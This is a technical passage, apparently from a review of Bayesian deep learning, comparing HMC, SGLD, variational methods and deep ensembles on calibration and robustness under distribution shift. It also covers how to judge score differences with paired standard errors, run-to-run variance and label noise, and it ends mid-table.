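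Samples from one run take less training than separate networks, so a low equivalent doesn't always mean wasted computation. Each cycle of cyclical SGLD lasted 50 epochs and supplied three samples, so 100 samples took about 1,700 epochs. A separately trained ResNet took 300, so the same budget would have trained five or six. For that amount of training, cyclical SGLD was roughly level with a deep ensemble on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it matched 12 or 13 ResNets, about twice as many as the budget would have trained. But the average has to run 100 networks on every new image, while the deep ensemble needs only a handful. Ashukha and colleagues find the same pattern for methods that sample from a training path in general. These methods needed between a fifth and a half of the training epochs of an equally good deep ensemble, but up to 25 times as many networks at test time.

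Snapshot ensembles pose a harder problem for the Bayesian interpretation. They use ordinary SGD with the same kind of cyclical schedule, add no noise, and save a copy of the network at the end of each cycle. On CIFAR-10 they were equivalent to more independently trained networks than cyclical SGLD was, for every architecture. The comparison is uneven because snapshot ensembles saved only one copy per 40-epoch cycle, and so used more than twice as much training per sample. On CIFAR-100, cyclical SGLD was ahead for both ResNets. But its noise was active for only 3 of every 50 epochs, which Ashukha and colleagues found worked much better on CIFAR-10 than the 10 epochs in the original paper. The large steps that carry the network to a new solution may matter more than sampling accurately around each one.

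### Accuracy and larger single networks

Even the calibrated log-likelihood depends on accuracy as well as on the quality of the probabilities. Across their methods and architectures, Ashukha and colleagues found a correlation above 0.86 between log-likelihood and accuracy, and above 0.95 after recalibration. The increase makes sense because recalibration removes differences in confidence that are unrelated to recognizing images. If a Bayesian average is more accurate than a single network, we would therefore expect it to have a lower calibrated NLL, so the lower NLL isn't separate evidence that the average estimates uncertainty better.

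Besides averaging, the most obvious way to raise accuracy is to use a better network. On CIFAR-100, one WideResNet had a calibrated NLL of 0.797, close to the 0.794 of ten averaged VGG16 networks, and it made slightly fewer errors (19.3% against 20.8%). A single VGG16 had a calibrated NLL of 1.087, so comparing the average only with that network would have made averaging look indispensable.

Abe and colleagues asked whether a deep ensemble has any advantage over a single network of similar accuracy. They found that it largely does not, because a larger single network could reproduce the benefits that researchers had credited to ensembles, including better uncertainty estimates and better results on images from a shifted distribution.

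Averaging an ensemble's predictions improves the Brier score by the variance of those predictions, so it helps most on images where the members disagree. Abe and colleagues found that a larger single network also improved on the small one for these images. Disagreement therefore seems to mark images that are hard for small networks, rather than images on which only an ensemble can do better.

They also found that single networks that do better on ordinary test images generally do better on shifted ones, and that ensembles follow the same trend. An ensemble was more robust than its members, but only by about as much as its better performance on ordinary images would predict.

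This result is limited evidence against Bayesian averaging, for two reasons. First, Abe and colleagues tested deep ensembles, and the HMC average made noticeably different predictions from a deep ensemble, so their conclusion may not carry over to a well-sampled posterior. Second, larger networks can also be averaged. Averaging ten WideResNets on CIFAR-100 gave a calibrated NLL of 0.595, far better than the 0.797 of one. For someone already using the largest network their hardware can fit, averaging may be the easiest improvement left. The result does, however, undermine the claim that averaging provides a kind of uncertainty that no single network could.

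### Controls for a fair comparison

The average and the single network should each have their own temperature, fitted on the same labelled images. The scores before scaling are also worth reporting, because a method that needs no correction is useful to someone without spare labelled data. The calibrated log-likelihood is computed after scaling, so it doesn't show this advantage of averaging.

For the ResNet-18, Sommer and colleagues' sampling phase took about 10% longer than the ordinary training before it. Eight chains therefore took about as much computation as training 17 networks, but the deep ensemble in their comparison had only eight. The difference was much larger at test time, when SMILE used 800 sets of weights and the ensemble used eight. Extra networks would have helped the ensemble. On CIFAR-100, Ashukha and colleagues' VGG16 ensembles improved from a calibrated NLL of 0.840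 with five networks to 0.794 with ten and 0.723 with a hundred. It is unknown whether 17 ResNet-18s would have matched SMILE.

A more accurate classifier usually has a better NLL, so claims about uncertainty need a comparison between classifiers of similar accuracy, which may require a larger single network or a smaller average. Differences in accuracy also distort a popular test of uncertainty that measures how well low confidence identifies a classifier's mistakes. Suppose a network makes ten errors, five with confidence 0.55 and five with confidence 0.95. If averaging corrects only the five low-confidence errors and changes nothing else, the average looks worse at identifying its mistakes, although it is the better classifier. Ashukha and colleagues conclude that these detection scores aren't comparable between models, because each model's mistakes define a different test. They suggest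 rejecting the same share of least confident images for every model and comparing accuracy on the rest.

Inventors of a new method usually tune it more carefully than the baselines, and settings can matter as much as the choice of method. In single runs of SMILE without preconditioning, changing how often the sampler adjusts its step size moved the NLL of the eight-chain average between 0.273 and 0.338, a range that includes the deep ensemble's 0.303. Baselines can be badly tuned even in a careful study. Ashukha and colleagues noticed that about 70 snapshots of a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 did as well as 100 separately trained networks, and suspected that they hadn't trained the separate networks for long enough. Comparing the single network's accuracy with published results for the same architecture is a simple check, and the networks at 82% and 85% on CIFAR-10 would have failed it.

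## Testing the average on shifted images

The comparisons so far used test images from the same collection as the training images. In use, a classifier soon has to classify images taken in fog, with a different camera or on another hospital's scanner. Averaging over weights should help with such images, because networks whose predictions agree on familiar images may disagree on unfamiliar ones, which makes the average less confident. Deep ensembles perform well on corrupted images. Averaging over the most accurate posterior samples available worked much less well, and on heavily corrupted images it did worse than a single network trained with SGD.

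### What familiar images leave open

A test score estimates the expected score on images like those in the test set. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.9 on each of a group of familiar photographs and classifies about 90% of them correctly. On blurred photographs, its confidence might still be 0.9 but its accuracy only 60%. Testing on the familiar images wouldn't reveal this gap, and a softmax temperature fitted to them can't correct it.

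In the simplest kind of distribution shift, covariate shift, the images change but the probability of each label given the image doesn't. A photo of a cat in fog is still labeled "cat", so NLL and the Brier score can be used as before. Other shifts change how common the classes are, or add images that belong to none of them. Those images have no correct label, so neither score applies to them.

### How a corruption test works

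CIFAR-10-C and its ImageNet counterpart, ImageNet-C, test covariate shift with artificial damage:

1. Train on undamaged images, and fit any softmax temperature on undamaged validation images.
2. Apply one type of damage, such as noise, fog or pixelation, to every test image at one of five severities. Keep the labels.
3. Compute accuracy, NLL, the Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE).
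4. Repeat for every type and severity, and compare the spread of scores across types at each severity.

With 16 types of shift, CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images become 800,000. The number of types varies between papers, so their averages aren't directly comparable. *Walking on the Fiber* (2025), which proposes a way to sample from an approximate posterior with less computation, used 15 types and had a competitive log-likelihood on only some of them.

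### Calibration that did not carry over

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues made the first large comparison of this kind in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer ResNets on ImageNet, then tested them on images with 16 types of damage, each at five severities. The table gives medians over the 80 damaged versions of CIFAR-10, except in the last column, which gives the upper quartile of ECE, the value that a quarter of the versions exceeded.

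| | Brier score | NLL | ECE, points | ECE, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 1.120 | 12.7 | 28.8 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.871 | 4.9 | 18.0 |
| MC-dropout | 0.349 | 0.771 | 3.4 | 17.4 |
| Variational inference | 0.363 | 0.823 | 6.4 | 18.7 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 0.653 | 3.7 | 11.0 |

(Their formula divides the Brier score by the number of classes, but these values exceed the maximum of 0.2 for that version, so they must be sums over classes.)

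Temperature scaling worked well on undamaged and mildly damaged images, but its ECE rose sharply as the damage got worse. The ensemble had the best Brier score and NLL, and its lead in calibration was largest under severe damage. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks. The ensemble also had the best median scores on ImageNet, with an NLL of 2.446, compared with 2.912 for one network and 2.837 after temperature scaling.

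The ranking of the other methods was less stable. Variational inference was the most robust method on MNIST digits, but Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on ImageNet. They write that dropout consistently beat temperature scaling, but dropout's median NLL on ImageNet was 3.046, worse than the unscaled single network's. On a dataset of advertisement clicks, temperature scaling worsened the Brier score under shift.

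Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not make it more accurate or better calibrated on images with medium or heavy damage. Extra capacity therefore didn't explain the ensemble's lead. However, Abe and colleagues later found that ensembles were only about as robust as one would expect from their performance on ordinary images.

### HMC on damaged CIFAR-10 images

Izmailov and colleagues found that sampling the posterior more accurately made the average less robust to image damage. They ran their HMC samples and the competing methods, most of which approximate the posterior crudely, through the same 16 types of damage at five severities. The accuracies on damaged images are means over all types and severities.

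| | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, damaged images | Same class as HMC, damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| Single SGD network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| SGHMC | 89.4% | 78.2% | 79.0% |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.6% | 76.4% | 80.9% |
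| Cyclical SGHMC, preconditioned | 87.5% | 73.4% | 79.7% |

HMC lost 18.7 points of accuracy on the damaged images, while SGLD lost only 10.5. This left HMC about as accurate as the single network, which it had beaten by six points on ordinary images, and at high severities the single network was more accurate. HMC's log-likelihood was also poor across the types of damage, while the results for ECE were mixed. The stochastic-gradient samplers whose predictions were closest to HMC's tended to be less accurate. The HMC chains also agreed less with one another on damaged images, where one chain and the average of the other two chose the same class 86% of the time, compared with 94% on ordinary images.

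Some failures were much larger than average. Under the heaviest pixelation, HMC's accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for a point estimate, although a person could still recognize the images.

Izmailov and colleagues reproduced the effect with a small network on MNIST by adding random noise to the test digits. At a noise level where SGD was still about 60% accurate, a single HMC sample was only about 20% accurate. They suggest that individual samples fit the training data less closely, and that averaging makes up for this on ordinary images but not on noisy ones. Cooling the posterior to a temperature of 0.001, which moves the samples towards solutions like SGD's, closed the gap. Cooling had not improved HMC's accuracy or NLL on ordinary film reviews, so it may help under shift even when it is unnecessary on familiar data.

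They expected the same improvement on CIFAR-10-C, but a later test gave this only limited support. In a small convolutional network, cooling to a temperature of 0.01 helped against noise, made little difference over all types of damage combined, and considerably worsened results on ordinary images.

### Weights that the training images never tested

That test comes from a follow-up paper that offers a more specific explanation. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, start from the corner pixels of MNIST digits, which are black, with value zero, in every training image. A unit in the first layer of a fully connected network computes

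$$z=b+\sum_i w_i x_i$$

If $x_i$ is zero in every training image, $w_i$ has no effect on any training prediction. The likelihood then doesn't depend on $w_i$, and under a prior that treats the weights as independent, the posterior splits into two factors:

$$p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\propto \bigl[p(\mathcal{D}\mid w_{-i})\,p(w_{-i})\bigr]\;p(w_i)$$

Here $w_{-i}$ stands for all the other weights. The posterior for $w_i$ therefore equals its prior, and HMC correctly samples it from that prior. Training to a point estimate with weight decay pushes the same weight to zero, because zero has the highest prior density and the training images have no effect on the weight.

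The difference has no effect until the pixel lights up. Suppose 100 pixels are always 0 in training and become 0.5 in a test image. With the prior variance of 1/5 that the HMC study used on CIFAR, they add a random amount to $z$ with variance

$$100\times 0.5^2\times\tfrac15=5$$

and so a standard deviation of 2.2. If the rest of the image would have given the unit an input of 1, the total is negative in about a third of the weight samples, and a ReLU unit then outputs zero. Every unit in the layer receives its own random amount. The point estimate has zeros in those 100 places, so its $z$ doesn't change.

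Averaging may not remove this noise. In a model that is linear in its weights, the random amounts would cancel in the mean prediction, but a deep network passes them through ReLUs and a softmax before the predictions are averaged. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks with bounded weights, a bright enough pixel of this kind determines the class a sampled network predicts regardless of the rest of the image, unless two classes are nearly tied.

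The same argument applies to any linear relationship between pixels that holds throughout the training images. This matters for photographs, which rarely have pixels that are always black. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value $x$. Together they contribute $(w_1+w_2)x$, so the labels can constrain only the sum of the weights, and their difference keeps its prior spread. Noise that raises the first pixel by 0.3 and lowers the second by 0.3 changes $z$ by $0.3(w_1-w_2)$. Under the same prior, this change has a standard deviation of 0.19. A point estimate with weight decay sets the two weights equal, so the change is zero.

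A convolutional layer depends on the relationships between pixels within the small patches its filters cover. Noise breaks these relationships, while shifting a digit sideways leaves the patches mostly unchanged, which suggests that noise should do more harm. In the experiments, HMC was indeed very vulnerable to noise and held up best against shifting, scaling, rotation and shearing.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues also tested the mechanism directly by finding the directions in which the MNIST training images vary most and least. Along directions with almost no variation, the HMC weights had nearly the same spread as the prior, while the point estimate's weights were close to zero. Noise along the 50 least variable directions hurt HMC but hardly affected the point estimate. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 most variable directions.

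By the same reasoning, the average should do poorly even on unshifted images when there are very few training images, because many directions will then be constant by chance. With 50 MNIST training images, HMC reached an accuracy of 53.4% on ordinary test digits, compared with 66.4% for the point estimate. With 1,000 training images, the two were nearly equal, at 90.3% and 90.2%.

This argument is a criticism of the prior, not of Bayes' rule. Using an independent normal prior on the weights means assuming that a pixel that never varies in the training images could matter as much as any other. That is a poor assumption for photographs, and the training images can't correct it. The point estimate's robustness also depends on weight decay, because without it the weights on those pixels stay at their random initial values.

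### Why ensembles and cheaper methods escape

A deep ensemble averages point estimates that each have near-zero weights in the untested directions. SWAG builds its distribution from late SGD steps, after weight decay has shrunk those weights, and MC-dropout switches off units in what is still a point estimate. Mean-field variational inference is a partial exception. It fits each weight separately, so it usually can't represent a wide spread along a combination of weights, but it can represent one for the weight of a pixel that is always black. On noisy MNIST digits its accuracy was 62.5%, between 43.2% for HMC and 70.6% for the point estimate.

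SGLD's robustness is harder to explain this way. SGLD adds noise in every direction, so a long enough run should give the untested weights about the same spread as HMC does. Either SGLD's chains had not moved that far, or something else also contributes to HMC's failure, such as the looser fit of its individual samples.

On damaged images, a less accurate model can still have a better NLL. With the small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, HMC was less accurate than the point estimate on most types of damage at the second-highest severity, but its log-likelihood and ECE were better on average. When the sampled networks disagree, their average is unsure, and an unsure mistake has a lower NLL than a confident one. Under heavy damage, the deep ensemble had a much better log-likelihood and ECE than HMC. Under the heaviest pixelation and impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white,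 HMC was also worse than the point estimate on both measures.

### Priors matched to the training images

If the prior causes the problem, a better prior should reduce it. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose one called EmpCov for the first-layer weights:

$$p(w^{1})=\mathcal{N}(0,\;\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the centred training images or, for a convolutional layer, of their patches, $\alpha$ is a scale factor, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the images have variance $\sigma^2$, the weights have a prior variance of $\alpha\sigma^2+\epsilon$, which is just $\epsilon$ where the images never vary. With $\epsilon=0.0001$, the 100 pixels in the example would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 2.2. The prior uses the images but not their labels, so it doesn't count the evidence in the labels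 twice.

The EmpCov prior recovered much of the lost performance. On CIFAR-10, HMC consistently matched deep ensembles on log-likelihood and ECE only when it used this prior. With a convolutional network on MNIST, EmpCov raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%. Priors with heavier tails, such as the Laplace distribution, did not solve the problem.

EmpCov did little to help that network with fog or extra brightness, which raise the average pixel value. Adding a constant $c$ to every pixel changes a filter's output by $c$ times the sum of the filter's weights, and EmpCov does not keep that sum near zero. A second prior that does keep it near zero greatly improved the results for fog and brightness but didn't help with Gaussian noise. Even with EmpCov, HMC still did worse than the point estimate on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast.

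EmpCov can also be harmful. In one test, ten added pixels revealed the label in every training image but not in the test images. These pixels vary a lot across the training images, so EmpCov allows large weights on them. For a fully connected network, the NLL was 1.146 with EmpCov, 0.598 with the normal prior and 0.527 for the point estimate.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) instead uses a prior that depends on the test input, so that uncertainty grows for inputs far from the training data. Its variational method was more accurate and better calibrated under covariate shift than existing methods on real and synthetic data.

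### Recognizing foreign images

HMC did better at a different task, detecting images that belong to none of the training classes. Izmailov and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 test images with images from CIFAR-100 or SVHN and used low confidence to identify the images from outside CIFAR-10. Their measure, AUC-ROC, is the probability that a random CIFAR-10 image gets a higher confidence than a random image from the other dataset. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

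| | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.882 | 0.991 |

ODIN and Mahalanobis, which were designed for this task, were far ahead on SVHN, whose images of house numbers look least like CIFAR-10. HMC's lead over the ensemble was clear on SVHN but tiny on CIFAR-100.

This is consistent with the corruption results, because detection only requires lower confidence on foreign images, while classifying a corrupted image requires picking the right class. Suppose noise on a photograph of a cat leads three sampled networks to give 0.9 to "cat", "dog" and "fox" respectively, with 0.05 for each of the other two classes. Their average is one third for each class. That low confidence would flag the image as unusual, but the average doesn't favor any class. A single network that gives "cat", "dog" and "fox" probabilities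 of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 is less likely to flag the image, but it classifies it correctly, with an NLL of 0.51 against 1.10 for the average. Random weights in untested directions can therefore improve detection while making classification much worse.

### Retinal photographs from another country

A hospital's classifier is more likely to face new equipment and new patients than artificially damaged images. Diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, has become the main medical test case for Bayesian neural networks. *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019) introduced a benchmark in which the classifier examines photographs of the retina and refers the cases it is least sure about to an expert. Both this benchmark and its successor, *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022),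 known as the RETINA Benchmark, include a test in which networks trained on photographs from the United States classify photographs from India.

Referring uncertain scans to experts is less useful when a classifier's confidence is unreliable. Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 scans wrong and refers the 200 it is least certain about. If those 200 include 80 of the errors, its accuracy on the other 800 is 97.5%. At a new site, its confidence might be unrelated to its errors. The 200 referrals would then include only about 20 of the 100 errors, and accuracy on the remaining scans would stay at about 90%, even though the experts would do the same amount of work.

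In *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026) describe variational networks as often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. They cite work that attributes this to the approximation rather than to Bayesian inference itself. That may explain the overconfidence, but the HMC results show that a closer approximation can still make a classifier less accurate under shift.

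### Calibration under real shifts

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest recent evidence on real shifts. They trained 420 models across eight tasks, which include classifying retinal photographs from several sites, mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different stains, and animal photographs from different places. They measured ECE and the Brier score on familiar and shifted images.

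Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated than their members on shifted images, whichever recalibration method they used, and their Brier scores improved even more. Starting from a foundation model, a network already trained on a very large, general image collection, also helped a great deal. Combining the two gave the best calibration overall.

For ensembles, scaling after averaging was usually better on familiar images, as Rahaman and Thiery had found, but scaling each network before averaging was better on shifted ones. This is probably because averaging calibrated networks makes the ensemble underconfident. That is an error on familiar images, but accuracy falls on shifted images, so the lower confidence may be about right for them.

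For single networks, the most effective fix was to add unrelated pictures of textures to the ordinary calibration images, about one for every ten, when fitting the correction. This improved calibration under shift even for medical scans, which look nothing like the textures. For ensembles, adding the textures often made calibration worse. On several tasks, better calibration under shift also came with worse calibration on familiar images, so the best choice depends on how much shift a user expects.

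Roschewitz and colleagues left Bayesian networks out of their study and referred readers to *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023), a large evaluation of Bayesian methods under shift. According to them, ensembling improved robustness in that evaluation more than any single Bayesian method did.

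## Judging what a difference in score shows

Comparisons between a Bayesian average and another method usually end in two scores, such as an NLL of 0.13 against one of 0.14. These scores alone don't show that the better-scoring method came closer to the posterior, that it would score better again on new images, that its predictions are good, or that people would make better decisions with it. Readers tend to draw all four conclusions, but each needs its own check.

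### Better scores from worse posteriors

Researchers often compare approximate samplers by test log-likelihood, which is minus the NLL on test data. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, show that this comparison can select the worst approximation. Their examples are small regression problems in which the exact posterior is available. In one, they drew 100 points around a straight line, with noise that grew from left to right, and fitted a model that assumes constant noise. They then widened a nearly exact approximation to the posterior. The test log-likelihood improved because the extra uncertainty about the line made up for the noise that the model left out. The exact posterior gives the slope a 95% interval from 0.63 to 1.07, while the best-scoring approximation gives −0.29 to 1.99, which includes both positive and negative slopes.

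The same thing happened with SWAG, without any deliberate widening. Deshpande and colleagues fitted a straight line to curved data and tried five final learning rates for SWAG, from 0.001 to 10. The largest rate gave the best test log-likelihood but the approximation furthest from the exact posterior. Anyone who tunes a sampler by its test score could likewise choose a poor approximation to the posterior.

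NLL measures how far a method's predictions are from the process that generated the data, but the quality of an approximation depends on its distance from the exact posterior. A method can therefore improve its NLL while moving further from the exact posterior, unless the exact posterior already predicts almost perfectly.

An approximation can score better than the exact posterior even when the model is correct. In another example, the model's form matched the data exactly, but there were only ten training points. Two widened approximations had a better test log-likelihood than the exact posterior, by more than chance would explain. They happened to put more probability near the true parameters. This doesn't contradict the optimality of the Bayesian average, because the true parameters were fixed here. The Bayesian average is optimal on average over all the parameters that the prior allows.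 With much more data the discrepancy should disappear, provided that the model is correct.

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, found similar failures in small neural networks, using long HMC runs as the reference. Their first regression task had no training data between −1 and 1, and HMC was very uncertain in that gap. Probabilistic backpropagation, a faster approximate method, made the same mean prediction with far less uncertainty, yet its test log-likelihood was higher, at −0.25 against −0.42 for HMC. The true curve happened to follow that mean prediction, so the unjustified confidence did not lower its score. In a two-class task, a variational method was also less uncertain than HMC and had the same test log-likelihood.

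Yao and colleagues also built a regression task on which the exact posterior was well calibrated, and there the scores were a better guide to the quality of an approximation. HMC had a test log-likelihood of −1.40 and SGHMC, whose predictions most resembled HMC's, had −1.27, a difference well within the error bars. Probabilistic backpropagation scored −106.78. So a test score can help to detect a bad approximation when the model suits the data, but nobody knows in advance whether a large image classifier suits its data.

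### Comparing predictions with HMC directly

A more direct test of how well a method approximates the posterior predictive distribution is to compare its predictions with those of a long HMC run on the same network and data. On CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues' deep ensemble agreed with HMC about as often as SGLD did, which is designed to sample the posterior, and more often than mean-field variational inference, which is designed to fit an approximation to it.

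On damaged images too, accuracy was a poor guide to closeness, as the total variation from HMC's predictions confirms (lower is closer).

| | Accuracy, damaged images | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | 78.8% | 0.214 |
| Deep ensemble | 77.0% | 0.220 |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 76.4% | 0.194 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 75.4% | 0.245 |
| One HMC chain against the others | 70.9% | 0.133 |

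Agreement on the top class misses differences in confidence, since probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 for "cat" count as the same answer. Total variation measures these differences. Izmailov and colleagues also plotted the entropy of the predictions and found the ensemble more confident than HMC, and SGLD slightly less confident. The comparison is only as reliable as the HMC samples, which may not cover the posterior. It also gives little information about the weights, though for a classifier the predictions matter more.

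### Standard errors over test images

Suppose the claim is only that one method predicts better than another. A different set of test images would have given different scores, and a standard error estimates by how much. Let $d_i$ be the score of classifier A on image $i$ minus the score of classifier B on the same image, and let $\bar d$ be the mean over $N$ images. Then

$$\text{SE}(\bar d)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

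This is a paired standard error. Pairing matters because both classifiers usually do badly on the same difficult images, and subtracting image by image cancels that shared difficulty. *Reference-based sensitivity analysis for bounded longitudinal outcomes* (Burger, 2026) gives the same formula for the sum of the differences, which is $N$ times larger.

For example, suppose the per-image NLL has a standard deviation of 1 for both classifiers and a correlation of 0.9 between them. With 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference is 0.014 if the two scores are treated as independent and 0.0045 if they are paired. A difference of 0.01 is therefore 0.7 standard errors under independence and 2.2 with pairing. Deshpande and colleagues use a stricter rule, which requires that the two separate 95% intervals not overlap. Here the difference would have to exceed 0.04 to meet it.

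*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper on testing language models, calls the improvement from pairing "free" because it needs no new data. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends pairing in general, and notes that chance alone produces a difference of more than one standard error 32% of the time and more than 1.96 standard errors 5% of the time.

A real difference in score can be too small to matter. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) compares two forecasts for voters who favour one of two parties with probability 0.6. If the forecaster knows which party they favour, correct forecasts of 0.6 have an expected NLL only 0.02 lower than forecasts of 0.5. Taking the exponential of a difference is another way to interpret it. Lowering NLL by 0.01 raises the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the true classes by 1%.

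### Variation between training runs

The paired standard error applies to two particular sets of trained weights. A claim about methods also has to allow for how much the scores would change if someone retrained the networks or redrew the weight samples.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer ResNet 100 times on CIFAR-10 for each of several sources of randomness, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. The standard deviation of the test NLL was between 0.007 and 0.008 whichever source they varied. Even changing one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent moved the NLL from 0.352 to 0.343.

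If each of two methods has a standard deviation of 0.0075 between runs, the difference between single runs has a standard deviation of 0.0106. Taking the square root of the sum of the squares of this and the 0.0045 from the test images gives a combined standard error of 0.0115. The difference of 0.01 that looked convincing is therefore less than one standard error. Five runs of each method would reduce the combined standard error to about 0.0065, but more runs can reduce only the part that comes from training.

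This sum somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because part of the variation between runs comes from the limited number of test images and is therefore counted twice. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) estimates the size of that part for accuracy, using 60,000 training runs of a 9-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points across runs, but the estimated standard deviation on unlimited new images was only 0.033 points. The quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test set were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half, so picking the best-scoring of many runs gains almost nothing on new images.

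The same may not hold for NLL, since one run can be more confident than another on every image. It also does not hold under distribution shift. For ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches, so tests on shifted images need more repeated runs.

Repeating a run of a Bayesian average means drawing a new set of weight samples, and the average should vary less between runs than a single network does. In Izmailov and colleagues' three runs of each method on CIFAR-10, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.14 points for single SGD networks and 0.10 for ensembles of 50. HMC's lead of 0.3 points over SGLD was about the size of the variation between runs of either method, so it is weak evidence that HMC is more accurate.

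In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) argue that an ideal comparison would also redraw the data and repeat the search for good settings, since both markedly affect results. They acknowledge that this takes too much computation for most researchers.

### One image among 10,000

The standard error can be misleading when a few images dominate the NLL. If a classifier gives the true class of one image a probability of $10^{-12}$, the penalty is 27.6, which adds 0.0028 to the average over 10,000 images. Four such images would add 0.011, more than the difference in the example above. But one image can add at most 0.0002 to the Brier score.

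If two classifiers' scores differ on only one image, by an amount $L$, the mean difference and the standard error given by the formula are both exactly $L/N$. A difference that depends on a single image is therefore never more than one standard error, however large $L$ is. If the scores differ by $L$ in the same direction on $k$ images, the mean difference is about $\sqrt{k}$ standard errors, so four such images are enough to reach the conventional level of significance.

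The opposite error is harder to notice. A classifier that makes such a mistake on one image in 10,000 has a 37% chance of making none on a test set of that size. Its measured NLL and standard error will then both be too low.

A simple precaution is to sort the images by the size of $d_i$ and look at the most extreme ones. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015) does this for two models of whether households with arsenic in their wells switched to another well. The total difference in log score was 10.2, with a standard error of 5.1. A case-by-case plot showed that the difference came from 10 to 15 households with high arsenic levels that hadn't switched, which one model predicted badly. The plot is more useful than the total because it helps identify what is wrong with the model.

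Clipping very small probabilities to a fixed floor limits how much one image can raise the average NLL. With a floor of 0.0001, one image can add at most 0.0009 to the average. But the choice of floor can change which classifier scores better. A floor of 0.001 would have reversed the NLL ranking of the two invented classifiers that each got 99 of 100 images right. Choosing the floor before seeing any scores is safest.

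The floor for clipping probabilities can be chosen according to which decision thresholds matter in practice. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) derives versions of NLL and the Brier score that count only the thresholds in a chosen range. For two classes, clipping every probability to lie between $a$ and $1-a$ gives the same scores, apart from a constant. A floor of 0.001 therefore hides serious errors if anyone would act on a probability below one in a thousand, and is reasonable otherwise.

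### Ambiguous and wrong labels

A low score may reflect the images more than the classifier, because uncertain labels limit how low the score can go, and that limit differs between datasets. Hoessly shows that matching the class frequencies doesn't make two datasets comparable. In each of two simulations, the event happened half the time. When the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, predictions with random errors of up to 0.2 had a median one-component Brier score of 0.179. When the true probabilities were bunched closer to 0.5, perfect predictions scored worse, at 0.200. Dividing each score by that of a constant forecast wouldn't help, because the constant forecast scores 0.25 in both simulations.

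Chance makes scores on small test sets even harder to interpret. In one of Hoessly's simulations, with 300 cases and evenly spread probabilities, 95% of the Brier scores for predictions equal to the true probabilities fell between 0.144 and 0.190. In another, where every true probability was below 0.2, such predictions scored worse in 6% of samples than a constant forecast of the observed frequency.

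Human classifications provide direct evidence of ambiguity in CIFAR-10. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) built the CIFAR10H dataset from 511,400 human classifications of the 10,000 test images, about 51 per image. They scored networks trained on the ordinary labels against the full distribution of human answers. A ResNet had an NLL of 0.25 on the original labels and 0.82 on the human ones. A VGG network had 0.26 and 0.71, so switching to the human labels reversed the ranking.

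Some of that increase is avoidable. After training on human labels for other images, a PyramidNet reached 0.28, so the lowest achievable score on the human labels can't be much higher than that. The ambiguity is concentrated in a minority of images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) computed an uncertainty score for each image from the same human answers, and more than 80% of the images scored below 0.1. Differences between good classifiers on CIFAR-10 may therefore depend on a fairly small number of difficult images.

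The floor also depends on how people chose the labels. If 60% of observers would call a picture a cat and the rest a dog, the floor in NLL is 0.67 when one random observer supplies the label. When 51 observers vote on the label, "cat" wins about 93% of the time, and the floor drops to 0.26. A classifier can therefore score better on labels chosen by vote than the disagreement among observers would suggest.

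Some labels are wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and showed each flagged image to five people. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. The table separates the images for which a majority agreed on a different class.

| | Errors | Share of test images | Majority chose another class |
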